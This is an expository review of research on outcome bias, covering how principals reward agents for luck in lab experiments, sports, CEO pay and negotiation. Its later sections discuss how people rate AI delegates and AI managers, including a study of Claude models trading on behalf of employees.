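Rubin and Sheremeta (2015), in *Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, tried to tell the two apart with 216 American students. The principal offered a wage and asked for an effort level between 0 and 14. The agent then chose his own effort level, with higher levels costing him more, and kept the wage whatever he chose. Each unit of output earned the principal 10 points. She could then spend up to 5 points to raise or cut the agent's pay by ten times what she spent.

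In the baseline version, output equaled effort. In the other two, the computer added a random number between −2 and 2 to the effort. The principal saw both the effort and the random number in one of these versions, and only their sum in the other.

Rubin and Sheremeta found that agents' effort averaged 6.40 without luck and 4.69 with it, whether or not the principal could see the luck. This drop would be expected if principals reward results, because luck then makes effort protect agents less, even when the principal can see that effort. If principals rewarded effort, luck they could see should make no difference. When agents did less than the principal asked, principals who could see both effort and luck cut the agents' pay by an average of 11.1 points after bad luck and 3.2 after good luck.

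A replication published in 2017 by a team in Innsbruck, Austria, used the same three versions and the same number of groups but got a different result. Hidden luck again reduced effort, but agents whose principals could see everything worked about as hard as agents in the version without luck.

Luck changed bonuses by very similar amounts in the two studies, although this finding seems to count against the idea that people repay results. When agents in Innsbruck did less than asked, principals cut their pay by 7.0 points after bad luck and raised it by 1.9 after good luck. That gap of 8.9 points compares with 7.9 in the American data. The Innsbruck gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and effort mattered much more. Whatever the luck, agents who fell short of the request fared more than 20 points worse than agents who met it.

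When the Innsbruck team reanalysed the American data, they found one clear difference from their own. In the first round with visible luck, American principals punished a third of the agents who had done at least what they were asked, compared with 7% in Innsbruck. This may be chance, because there were so few cases. But agents who saw effort go unrewarded at the start may have decided it wasn't worthwhile and stopped trying, which left them no way to find out that principals would usually have rewarded them. The two studies' results differ on whether visible luck discourages agents, but are fairly consistent in showing that it has some effect on bonuses.

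Reciprocity towards results still can't explain how the principal in Minnesota judged the agent who chose the sure sum, because he brought her the same amount whatever the die showed. An explanation has to include what she compared that amount with. The Innsbruck team suggest that a principal uses the effort she asked for as a reference point for judging the actual result. If good luck made up for an agent's shortfall, she still got what she wanted and tended to let him off. This is also a comparison, but with a target rather than a forgone outcome.

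### Holding agents to results on purpose

Principals may rate agents by results on purpose, even when luck plays a part. Holmström's point that paying by results gives agents a reason to work can apply even to a principal who has read every message. The van owner still doesn't know whether her broker spent an hour checking what similar vans sell for or refused the £9,000 on a hunch. If he knows he will lose stars for a lost sale, he has a reason to spend the hour. But the threat works only if she carries it out, and sometimes that will mean taking stars off a broker who did check.

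Gurdal and colleagues point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote that we hold a man responsible "in order to make him different". On this view, blame is a rule that everyone knows beforehand, and it can make agents more careful in general even if it is unfair in a particular case. This would explain why people blame strangers they will never deal with again. Blaming them makes some sense as a way to uphold the rule, though little as a message to the stranger. The view also fits the behavior of Mukherjee and Tracy's principals, most of whom planned before the draw to pay more for good luck and then did so.

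The defence applies only when the agent can do something useful that the principal can't see. In Minnesota he couldn't, because the odds were on the screen and no preparation would have helped him predict a die roll. In the experiments where the principal could see the random number, she could also see the agent's effort. As Rubin and Sheremeta note, Holmström's reasoning implies that she should have paid for the effort and ignored the luck.

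Basing an agent's pay partly on luck may even do harm. *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) found that luck biased principals' judgments when effort was perfectly visible, and that this weakened agents' incentive to work. The Innsbruck results suggest that this harm is avoidable, but they offer no evidence that luck-based bonuses made anyone try harder.

A defender could reply that the rule is worth following everywhere because it is right in most cases and people can't check each time whether anything is hidden. That's plausible, but a principal who applies the rule without checking whether it suits the case is hardly following a deliberate policy. She is acting out of habit, so the fifth explanation reduces to the first. The defence still holds in ordinary work, where a principal who saw the decision often didn't see the preparation behind it.

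### Would they stand by it?

Loewenfeld designed an experiment to test whether people reward luck by mistake or as a deliberate policy. Principals decide when an agent should get a £10 bonus, which otherwise goes to a different agent, so they save nothing by withholding it. They then read a summary of their own decisions and the incentives these create, and can revise them. People who rewarded luck by mistake should correct their decisions, especially if they find that they have been rewarding the worse choice, while those who meant to do it should leave their decisions alone or even give luck more weight. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, lists the experiment as completed in March 2025, but no results seem to be public yet.

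The evidence is mixed on whether this influence is a mistake. Most of the few students Baron and Hershey asked rejected the influence of results, which suggests a mistake, but most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants endorsed it. In an earlier experiment, reported in Loewenfeld (2024), *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, principals seemed to be swayed by results either completely or not at all, and the less cognitively sophisticated showed more bias. This also points towards a mistake, at least for many of them.

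The most likely explanation is that most people react out of habit to how things might have gone. The habit is useful when they can't see what an agent did, and some of them would probably defend it if asked. When there is a bonus to hand out, sharing and reciprocity probably add to the effect.

It matters to anyone collecting ratings how many raters would defend letting luck affect their scores. Suppose the van owner learns that she would have given her broker's refusal five stars if a sale had followed and two if the buyer had walked out. If that embarrasses her, a better question could have produced a rating she would stand by. If she says she wants her brokers to answer for lost sales whatever the reason, "correcting" her rating would mean overruling her. Perhaps her view should prevail, at least in deciding what she pays them, but her two stars would still be a poor guide to whether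 refusing £9,000 was a good decision.

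## Does luck decide pay, ratings and careers outside the laboratory?

Luck affects all three, but outside the laboratory it is harder to separate from skill. Experimenters can produce luck by throwing a die, but researchers studying a football club or a company have to find some part of a result that the person responsible couldn't have controlled, and see whether ratings, pay or jobs change with it. Some use near misses, where almost identical performances ended in success or failure. Others use outside events, such as a jump in the price of oil. If that part of the result isn't really luck, rewarding it may be reasonable.

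### Shots that hit the post

When a footballer's shot hits the post, a few centimetres can decide whether it goes in. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) used such shots to compare players who had performed almost equally well. As they explain in The Conversation, they collected more than 13,000 shots, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched goals with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in skill between the players who scored and those who didn't.

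Sports journalists still gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. Fans also rated the scorers more highly, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page was a professor. A lucky goal helped a player most when it was critical to the result, or when he was up and coming rather than established.

The journalists can defend their ratings, because a match rating partly records what a player contributed, and a goal is a contribution even if it was lucky. The coaches don't have that defence, since they were choosing players for a match that hadn't happened yet. Gauriot and Page found that neither better play after the goal nor better expected play in the next match explained the extra playing time, so a boost in confidence from scoring doesn't seem to account for it. A coach might find it awkward to bench someone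 the fans are praising, in which case the fans are judging by results and the player still benefits from luck.

When two shots are this similar, scoring is almost no extra evidence of a player's ability, whether he is new or established. Coaches have more to learn about newcomers, but that doesn't justify the extra weight they gave to a newcomer's goal. They were probably treating goals as a sign of ability, a rule that usually works but doesn't for shots this similar.

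*Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026) also compared narrowly scored goals with narrow misses, and found that scoring raised light-skinned players' ratings by significantly more than other players'. This weakens the journalists' defence that they were just recording contributions, because a goal is worth the same to the team whoever scores it.

### Close games

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how NBA basketball coaches change their five starting players after close games. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in data from over 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the starters after a close loss than after a close win.

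A coach may have good reasons, not visible in the score, to change his team after a one-point loss, but those reasons should be about as common after a one-point win. Teams that won by a point and teams that lost by a point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Yet the probability of a change dropped sharply from a one-point loss to a one-point win.

The researchers ran a second test using free throws, the unopposed shots a player takes after a foul. The other team's coach can do very little about whether they go in. A team takes about 25 a game and makes about 75% of them. When the opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his own starters in the next game. The effect is small, but the difference in shooting is worth only two or three points. A coach could perhaps tell his players to foul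 the worst shooters, but if some coaches were good at this, their opponents would shoot consistently badly, and they don't. Betting markets couldn't predict which team would be luckier either.

The coach is judging his own plan as well as his players, so this isn't purely a case of a principal rating an agent. He may also change the team to show the owner that he is doing something, since owners often fire coaches who lose. If so, he could understand that a one-point loss means little. Even then, the changes would hurt the team. According to BYU News, the three economists estimate that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season.

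In *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?*, Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) found the same pattern again in the NBA, and in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American professional football. In some cases it had weakened over time.

### Keeping or losing a job

Company boards sometimes face a similar choice when they decide whether to keep a chief executive. The shareholders are the principals, and the board acts for them. In *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021), Raphael Flepp compares companies whose shareholders made a very small gain over the year with companies whose shareholders made a very small loss. No chief executive can control the share price precisely enough to choose between the two, so which one occurs is close to random.

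Flepp used about 28,000 annual observations of large American companies between 1993 and 2018. Boards forced out the chief executive in 2.9% of them. Chief executives were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs when the company's share return was just above zero than when it was just below, a reduction of roughly half. The gap was similar between companies that barely beat the S&P 500 share index and those that barely fell short of it.

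A board might have a decent reason for treating zero as special. Shareholders may be angrier about a small loss than about a small gain, and the board may need to respond to them even if it sees little difference itself. Flepp and Meier (2024), in *Struck by Luck*, found some support for this. Luck influenced dismissals more when misinformed institutional investors were pressuring the board. But it influenced them less when directors were more experienced, which suggests that some directors mistake luck for ability.

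Narrow successes may also matter early in a career. Gauriot and Page mention a study of young researchers in the Netherlands, in which those who just qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who just missed out. The winners didn't publish more in the years after the award, but they later won much more funding. This is weaker evidence of bias than the football result, because a grant pays for time and equipment that can help a researcher's later work, while a lucky goal doesn't help a player in the next match.

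### Chief executives and the price of oil

Research on executives' pay has mostly used outside events to measure luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, first studied the largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. At the end of 1985, for example, the price of oil fell sharply because Saudi Arabia decided to produce more, which no American chief executive could have prevented. They then studied 792 large corporations between 1984 and 1991, measuring luck by changes in exchange rates and in the average performance of each company's industry.

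Their method has two steps. They first estimated how much of a company's performance the outside event could predict, and then how much the chief executive's pay moved with that predicted part. By Holmström's informativeness principle, it shouldn't move at all in a simple model, because the board can observe the price of oil and allow for it. The table shows how much total pay rose when performance improved, first for improvements in general and then for those due to luck:

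| Source of luck | Improvement in performance | Pay rise in general | Pay rise when due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | Profit rate up 1 percentage point | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Oil price | Shareholder wealth up 1% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Exchange rates | Profit rate up 1 percentage point | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Exchange rates | Shareholder wealth up 1% | 0.31% | 0.57% |
| Industry average | Profit rate up 1 percentage point | 2.1% | 4.0% |
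| Industry average | Shareholder wealth up 1% | 0.25% | 0.29% |

The estimates for luck are imprecise, and the last one could easily be zero. Together, though, they suggest that boards paid about as much for lucky gains as for any others, even in salaries and bonuses, which they could have adjusted to remove luck.

Bertrand and Mullainathan think chief executives are paid for luck because of what they call skimming, not because boards are fooled. In this account, many chief executives have so much influence over the board that they more or less set their own pay. They hold back for fear that shareholders will notice, but shareholders watch less closely when the company is doing well, for whatever reason. Skimming would explain pay for luck without anyone having misjudged a decision, so it isn't outcome bias.

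Skimming should be harder when a large shareholder sits on the board, and the data mostly support this. Each additional board member who owned at least 5% of the company reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%, although the lower figure was not statistically significant. When no such shareholder was on the board, a chief executive with nine years in the job got about a third more pay for luck than a new one, presumably because they had appointed friends to the board over those years. Pay for luck did not clearly rise with tenure at companies that had a large shareholder on the board.

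These results also suggest that some boards can tell luck from skill. But a large shareholder may be better at spotting luck as well as at resisting the chief executive. Companies with large shareholders differ in other ways too, and Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that changing a company's governance wouldn't necessarily change how it pays its chief executive.

### Good reasons to pay for luck

When oil is expensive, oil companies may compete harder for people who can run them. A board might then raise its chief executive's pay to stop a rival from poaching the executive, even if it doesn't believe the executive caused the price rise. This is the best defence of pay for luck, and it's hard to rule out.

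Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign that firms pay executives for luck to keep them from leaving. Industries where more chief executives changed jobs did not pay more for luck, and on one measure they paid less. But, as the researchers admit, the threat of leaving can raise someone's pay even if they never leave. Their answer to another defence, that boards were rewarding executives for foreseeing the change in oil prices, is more convincing. Their estimates are for the average oil executive, who can't have been unusually good at forecasting.

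Amore and Schwenen (2022), in *Hiring Lucky CEOs*, report that lucky chief executives are more likely to move to the top job at another company. They earn more there, and the company then does worse than those that hired less lucky ones. If that's right, the current board would have a sound reason to pay to keep a lucky chief executive, who might really leave, partly because other boards mistake luck for talent.

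However, Amore and Schwenen's measure of luck is doubtful. It is the company's market value, predicted from the oil price, economic growth and employment, and also from the company's size, profitability, previous value and industry. The first three are the same for every company in a given year, and the comparisons largely hold the year constant, so a "lucky" chief executive may simply be one who ran a large and valuable company. The results hardly changed when they left out the company's own characteristics, but the prediction still used its industry. A typical difference in the measure corresponds to a nearly fivefold difference in market value, much more than the business cycle is likely to produce.

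Boards have another reason to pay for luck when it lasts. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* (Vikander, 2018) describes a model in which a company promises its chief executive a bonus but could later refuse to pay it. A company that expects several good years has more to lose if the chief executive leaves, so it is more likely to pay the bonus. Knowing this, the chief executive works harder. Vikander and two colleagues found that American companies paid more for luck when it tended to persist. This fits the model, but it would also fit boards competing with rivals for the same chief executive.

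Good luck may also change the job itself. In *Using Global Shocks to Understand the Level and Structure of Executive Compensation*, Hummels, Munch and Zhang (2026) found that Danish chief executives earned more when world trade made their companies larger or more volatile. The most able chief executives added more than 100 times their own pay to the value of the company, partly by limiting losses. A larger company gains more from a good decision, so it makes sense for it to pay more for someone who makes good ones. A 2018 seminar abstract from the University of Oslo, apparently about an earlier stage of this work, described the extra pay as a reward for good luck, so the researchers seem to have changed their minds about what counts as luck.

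### What later data did to the pay result

Davis and Hausman (2020), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, studied 78 American oil and gas companies over 24 years and found that a 10% rise in the oil price was associated with a 2% rise in executives' pay. The effect was larger when more company insiders sat on the board, as would be expected if executives were using weak oversight to raise their own pay, known as skimming. Danis (2015), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Pay-for-Luck, and Double-Dipping in CEO Compensation (Digest Summary)*, describes a study in which chief executives' pay followed either luck or performance relative to rivals, whichever paid them more. This pattern was stronger in well-governed companies, which is hard to reconcile with skimming.

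Pay for luck seems to have fallen a lot in American companies more generally. Choi, Gipper and Shi (2020), in *Executive Pay for Luck*, estimate that between 1997 and 2006 a chief executive received $3.46 for every $1,000 of profit that came from luck. Over the next ten years that amount fell by 98%, and two other measures of pay for luck fell by about half. Pay for luck fell more in companies that went further in adopting new rules on explaining executives' pay to shareholders. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the rules caused the fall, since much else changed at the time. If boards paid for luck only to keep their executives, lucky executives must have become much cheaper to keep after 2006, and that would need explaining.

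Many researchers also came to believe that boards reward good luck more than they punish bad luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan had noticed that oil executives' average pay always rose when the price of oil rose but didn't always fall when the price fell, and Davis and Hausman found a similar imbalance. Davis and Hausman also report that the chief executives of 30 large oil and gas companies lost an average of more than half a million dollars a year in pay when prices collapsed between 2014 and 2016, so executives aren't completely protected from bad luck.

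In *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020) tested for the imbalance across all industries, using pay data from 1992 to 2014. The test involves at least 17 choices, such as which returns to count as luck and whether to measure pay in dollars or percentages. They tried more than 200 combinations, and fewer than 3% showed a statistically significant imbalance of the expected kind. They could reproduce the earlier result with the earlier method, but it disappeared when they made small changes to that method or used data from 2002 to 2014. An imbalance may still exist in oil, where luck is unusually easy to measure, but it doesn't look like a general feature of executive pay.

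### Sales staff and fund managers

Staff appraisals are more familiar than executive pay, but there is less evidence about them. Marshall and Mowen's 1993 study of how people evaluate salespeople, which Lefgren and colleagues cite, found outcome bias. However, its participants rated decisions in hypothetical cases with a good result, a bad result or no result, so it belongs with the laboratory evidence. Data from real sales teams would be harder to interpret, because managers who never hear the sales calls have good reason to judge salespeople by their sales figures.

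Investors are in much the same position. Sirri and Tufano (1998) found that people put their money into mutual funds with high recent returns. Most of these investors have never examined the manager's decisions, so following returns makes sense only to the extent that past returns predict future ones after fees. If past returns predict poorly, investors are overestimating how much they can learn about a manager from them, which is a costly mistake but not quite outcome bias. A better test for outcome bias would be a comparison like Flepp's, between funds that finished just above and just below a well-known index, because the two groups of managers would have performed almost equally well.

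### Compared with the experiments

The near misses show that luck influences even NBA coaches and company directors, who are experienced professionals with a lot at stake. The bias in the laboratory studies therefore can't be explained only by inexperience or low stakes.

But they may be making a different mistake from the principals in the laboratory, who knew the odds and sometimes watched the die fall. Nobody tells a coach that his opponents were lucky with their free throws, and he may not notice or may not realise how much it mattered. In experiments in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (2026), Hong and Henrich found that people generally underestimate the role of chance when they judge performance. The coach might change his mind if he saw the shooting figures. The laboratory results suggest that some of the effect would remain even then, but the field data can't show how much.

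The field studies also compare good luck with bad luck, and include no ratings from people who didn't yet know the result. So they can't show whether success raises a rating more than failure lowers it, as happened with the imaginary financial advisor. The research on executive pay comes closest to testing this, and Daniel and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the same pattern in general.

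Real evaluators seem able to change, which experiments lasting a few rounds could hardly have shown. Pay for luck has fallen, and so has the effect of narrow losses in some sports. But the change isn't always an improvement. Boards, for example, seem to have replaced one arbitrary threshold with another. Flepp found that over the years they paid less attention to whether shareholders had barely made or lost money, but more to whether the company had barely beaten the S&P 500. Boards had started to use comparisons with other companies in executives' contracts.

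There still seems to be no field study of this kind on clients rating their own financial advisors, or on customers rating someone who negotiated for them. The nearest evidence comes from journalists, coaches and boards, who usually judge on behalf of other people. A client who has just lost her own money might well be more influenced by luck than these groups are, as Mukherjee and Tracy's comparison of principals and judges suggests.

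## Are negotiators and AI systems rated the same way?

Results influence how people rate both negotiators and AI systems, but the evidence is less direct than it is for financial advisors. A negotiation has no explicit random draw, so it is harder to tell how much of the price was due to luck. In the AI experiments, people mostly rated someone who had used an algorithm, or an AI manager that was judging them, so applying those findings to an AI delegate takes some inference.

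### What luck means in a negotiation

When the van owner's broker negotiates with a buyer, the price depends partly on things the broker didn't choose, such as the most the buyer would pay, whether he needs a van by Monday, and whether he is seeing another one that afternoon. The buyer has good reason to keep all this to himself. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch and hides her deadline because the seller could hold out for more if he knew about it.

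Suppose two brokers, Amy and Ben, are selling identical vans for clients, and a dealer would pay £8,000 for either van. Amy sells to a buyer for £9,000 when the buyer would have paid up to £9,200. Ben sells to a buyer for £9,400 when the buyer would have paid up to £11,000. Amy got £1,000 of the £1,200 available above the dealer's price, or 83%, while Ben got £1,400 of £3,000, or 47%. Ben's client ends up with £400 more than Amy's, although Amy got closer to her buyer's limit.

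Neither owner learns the buyer's limit, so each has to compare the price with a reference point, such as a target she had in mind or what a neighbour got for a similar van. If both owners hoped for £9,200, Ben succeeded and Amy failed.

A good broker may get the buyer to mention a deadline, or find a second buyer to compete with the first, so the other side's circumstances are only partly luck. Luck is only what the broker couldn't have found out or changed, and an owner may struggle to identify that part even after reading every message. A good price in a single deal is therefore weak evidence of a good negotiator, though usually better evidence than a winning lottery ticket is of a good investor.

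### Disappointed by a good deal

Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2002 that negotiators were less satisfied when the other side accepted their first offer immediately than when they had to bargain, even if the quick deal was objectively better. Immediate acceptance made them think about how much more they could have got.

Their disappointment makes some sense, because a quick yes suggests that the buyer would have paid more, but the offer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the broker can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be £9,000, £9,500, £10,000 or £10,500, and if he refuses, the dealer will pay £8,000.

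| Price asked | Chance that the buyer accepts | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| £9,000 | 100% | £9,000 |
| £9,500 | 75% | £9,125 |
| £10,000 | 50% | £9,000 |
| £10,500 | 25% | £8,625 |

The best price to ask is £9,500. If the buyer accepts it, there is a two-in-three chance that he would have paid more, and on average he would have paid another £500. An owner who marks the broker down for this is penalising the best decision available. In ordinary haggling, though, the broker could have started higher and come down, so a quick acceptance may mean the opening price was too low. The owner would have to look at what the broker knew beforehand to tell a good decision from a bad one.

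Satisfaction also depends on more than money. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) found that when people negotiate, they care about how the negotiation went and how they got on with the other side, as well as about the terms.

Yang and Nyarko show how much satisfaction can change while the price stays the same. They had people negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs, and 319 of them reached an agreement and rated it. Some pairs, chosen at random, then got help from a large language model as a neutral mediator. It interviewed each side in confidence and suggested a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs.

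People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't. But the model kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and suggested a lower one in the other two. It mostly added terms that people had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

Those terms may have been valuable, so the extra satisfaction could reflect a real gain. But Yang and Nyarko didn't measure what the agreements were worth to either side, and they point out that people may simply have liked the attention of an interview or the idea of a "win-win" offer. Pairs without the go-between weren't interviewed. Someone judging the go-between by these ratings couldn't tell how much of the 0.74-point difference came from better terms.

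The people in these studies were rating deals they had made themselves. A client who hires a negotiator usually isn't present for the negotiation, so she may give less weight to how it was conducted and more to the price. That would make outcome bias more likely, but this is a guess.

### When the agent uses an algorithm

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, tested whether people still judge by results when an algorithm made the choice. In their experiment at the University of Trento in Italy, agents could either decide how much of a principal's money to put into a risky investment or leave the decision to an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised the agent, either before or after learning the result.

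Ismagilova (2023), in *Human technology interaction*, gives an earlier, more detailed account of the experiment. The experiment involved 901 people in Britain and used the same odds as the Tilburg experiment on investing. Principals could raise or cut the agent's pay by up to 50 points. Those who didn't know the result gave an average of 20.6 points, while those who knew it gave 11.8 points more after a success and 9.2 points less after a failure.

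Using the algorithm made no detectable difference to how much principals rewarded agents by results. A success added 12.1 points to the reward of agents who had used the algorithm and 11.5 points to the reward of those who had chosen for themselves. A failure took off 10.3 and 8.2 points respectively. But these comparisons are very imprecise. After a success, the true gap between the two kinds of agent could plausibly be 14 points in either direction, which is larger than the effect of the success itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that principals still reward by results when an algorithm makes the choice, but it leaves unclear whether they do so to the same extent.

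In the *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) experiment, people judged someone who had delegated a task to either a person or a machine. They judged the delegator significantly more leniently when a machine had failed than when a person had, but after a good result it made no difference which had done the task. The delegators didn't seem to expect this. Agents in Trento didn't seem to either, since about half of them used the algorithm whether or not their principals would know the result.

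The leniency may not extend to the machine. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), cited by Ismagilova, found that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Perhaps people are lenient toward someone whose machine fails because they blame the machine instead. If so, bad luck could hurt an AI delegate's ratings more than a human agent's, because the user deals with the AI delegate directly and has no one else to blame. The Trento experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it rated a machine. Its "algorithm" also had no skill to rate, since it picked an amount at random from those that people had chosen in an earlier session.

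Ismagilova mentions two 2022 studies in which people showed outcome bias when judging the AI decision maker itself. Bankins and colleagues studied personnel decisions, and Formosa and colleagues studied the allocation of medical resources.

### AI managers with good and bad news

A larger study had people rate an AI system that made a decision about them. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) ran two experiments with 2,505 people, who played an online puzzle game in teams to identify a robber. When the players rated the AI manager, they believed it had evaluated their play and picked the best player for a 50p bonus, but the choice was random.

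In one experiment, players read a short description of the manager before hearing its decision. Some read that it had strong problem-solving abilities and tackled challenges confidently, while others read that it sometimes had difficulty with complex problems and preferred guidance. Everyone rated the manager on six qualities, including fairness, competence and leadership.

The decision mattered much more than the description. Leaving aside what other factors explained, whether the manager had picked the player accounted for 4.6% to 7.5% of the variation in each rating. The description accounted for at most 1.4% and had no clear effect on ratings of fairness or trust. In the other experiment, players saw only a computer-generated face designed to look more or less competent. The decision again had by far the largest effect, and how competent the face looked hardly mattered.

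Han and colleagues conclude that signs of competence matter most after bad news. Among players who had read a description and weren't picked, those with the more competent manager rated it higher on all six qualities. Among players who were picked, the description clearly affected only ratings of leadership. But about twice as many players weren't picked as were, which made small effects easier to detect among those who weren't, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two groups. Their conclusion is therefore less certain than the finding that the decision influenced ratings.

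These players may also have been responding to more than luck. They thought the manager had evaluated them, so a player who believed she had played best had some reason to think less of a manager that chose someone else. The descriptions were also weak evidence, since confidence and initiative are poor indicators of how well a manager can judge a puzzle game. Still, the study shows that people's ratings of an AI system can depend heavily on whether its decision favored them. Unlike the manager, an AI delegate acts for the person who rates it, but its users will also be rating a system that brought them good or bad news.

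When an AI system's work takes many steps, people may also blame the wrong part of it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisors, one for attack and one for defence. Players saw all the advice but learned their final score only at the end. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong advisor and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample is small, and players could at least see from a low score that something had gone wrong. A long negotiation could cause similar confusion, since the user learns the result only after many offers.

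### Better negotiators that nobody noticed

Ratings can also make the opposite error and miss a real difference between agents. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which its AI model Claude bought and sold things for 69 Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person then got an AI delegate with $100 to spend. The delegates found one another's listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone.

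Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. People carried out the deals from one of these runs by exchanging the actual goods. In that run, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the other two runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead.

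The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The averages may somewhat overstate the advantage, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

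Participants then saw what they had bought and sold in all four runs, without knowing which model had represented them, and rated the results. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. On a seven-point scale, they were 0.2 points more satisfied with deals by Opus, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

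Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The figures only partly support this. With 28 people, the true share who would prefer their Opus run could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, and the true difference in satisfaction could be as large as 0.7 points. Some people may have noticed something, but it would have been much less obvious to them than the difference in prices was to Anthropic's researchers.

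The researchers had two advantages. They could compare the same item across runs, and they could pool 782 transactions. A participant saw a few deals for different things, at prices that also depended on who happened to want them. Suppose this sort of chance typically moves the price of an item by $10 in either direction (a standard deviation of $10). If she compares the average price from *n* sales by each model, the standard error of the difference is

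10 × √(2/n) dollars

A participant would need about 111 sales by each model for a $2.68 advantage to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a difference from chance. In the main run, the average participant took part in about five deals, counting purchases and sales.

The $10 is invented, but the problem is general. A user can rate her AI delegate by the price it got, but if most of the variation in price comes from who was on the other side, her rating will mostly reflect that. The delegate's skill also affects the price, though too little for her to notice. Her rating can therefore be very sensitive to results and still be a poor guide to which delegate is better.

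Some failures are easier to notice than others. One participant's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which was easy to notice, but someone who got $38 for a bike had no obvious reason to think the price should have been $65.

Reading the messages might not have helped much either. Some participants had told their delegates to bargain hard, and others had asked them to be nice. Hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on how often items sold, or on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices these sellers had set. A user who rated her delegate highly for sounding tough would have been rewarding a style that had no clear effect on the result.

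### The help people prefer

People also may not prefer the kind of AI help that benefits them most. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides, but they didn't know exactly what each colour was worth to the others. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An "advisor" recommended a move that the player could change, a "coach" commented on a move the player had drafted, and a "delegate" made the move without asking. Players could also ignore the help and move for themselves.

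When asked which kind of AI help they would want next time, 44% of participants chose the advisor, only 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no help. Yet only the delegate seemed to make groups better off. In an earlier study without AI, groups achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Groups with the delegate available achieved about 8 percentage points more than that, compared with less than 1 point more for the advisor and about 3 for the coach.

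The delegate's advantage is uncertain. It was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison group also came from an earlier study, so the two sets of players may have differed in other ways. The gain was for the group as a whole, and the evidence that individual players earned more is even weaker.

They attribute this to people diluting the model's advice. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than they made it larger. Only about 30% changed their own offers after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may have contributed, since the model took about 10 seconds to respond and players had 60 seconds for each turn.

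The players weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the advisor. One player liked it because "I still have full control", and people can reasonably give up some money for that. They also had little way of knowing how much money they were giving up, because the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the model was better at the game than most people. A company that chose between these designs by asking users which they liked would have picked the advisor and learned very little about which design led to better trades.

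## What behaviour do outcome-biased ratings reward?

An agent can't control his luck, but he can choose options that usually look good afterwards. If his principal rates him by results, he gets the best ratings by picking whatever is most likely to beat the alternative. Sometimes this bias only adds noise to his ratings, but in other cases it creates a perverse incentive by rewarding him for choosing the option she likes less.

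Loewenfeld gives the example of a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Floods are rare, so in most years a dike looks like a waste of money, and voters who judge by results re-elect politicians who didn't build one. Voters may do this even if they would have chosen to build the dike beforehand. Loewenfeld cites an estimate that spending too little on disaster preparedness costs American taxpayers about $4 billion in a typical year. Voters' outcome bias is only one possible reason for the underspending.

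### A worse option that usually wins

Loewenfeld also has a numerical example. An agent chooses between two options, G (good) and B (bad), and chance then picks one of three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G pays | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| B pays | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| G minus B | 11 | −4 | −4 | 1 |

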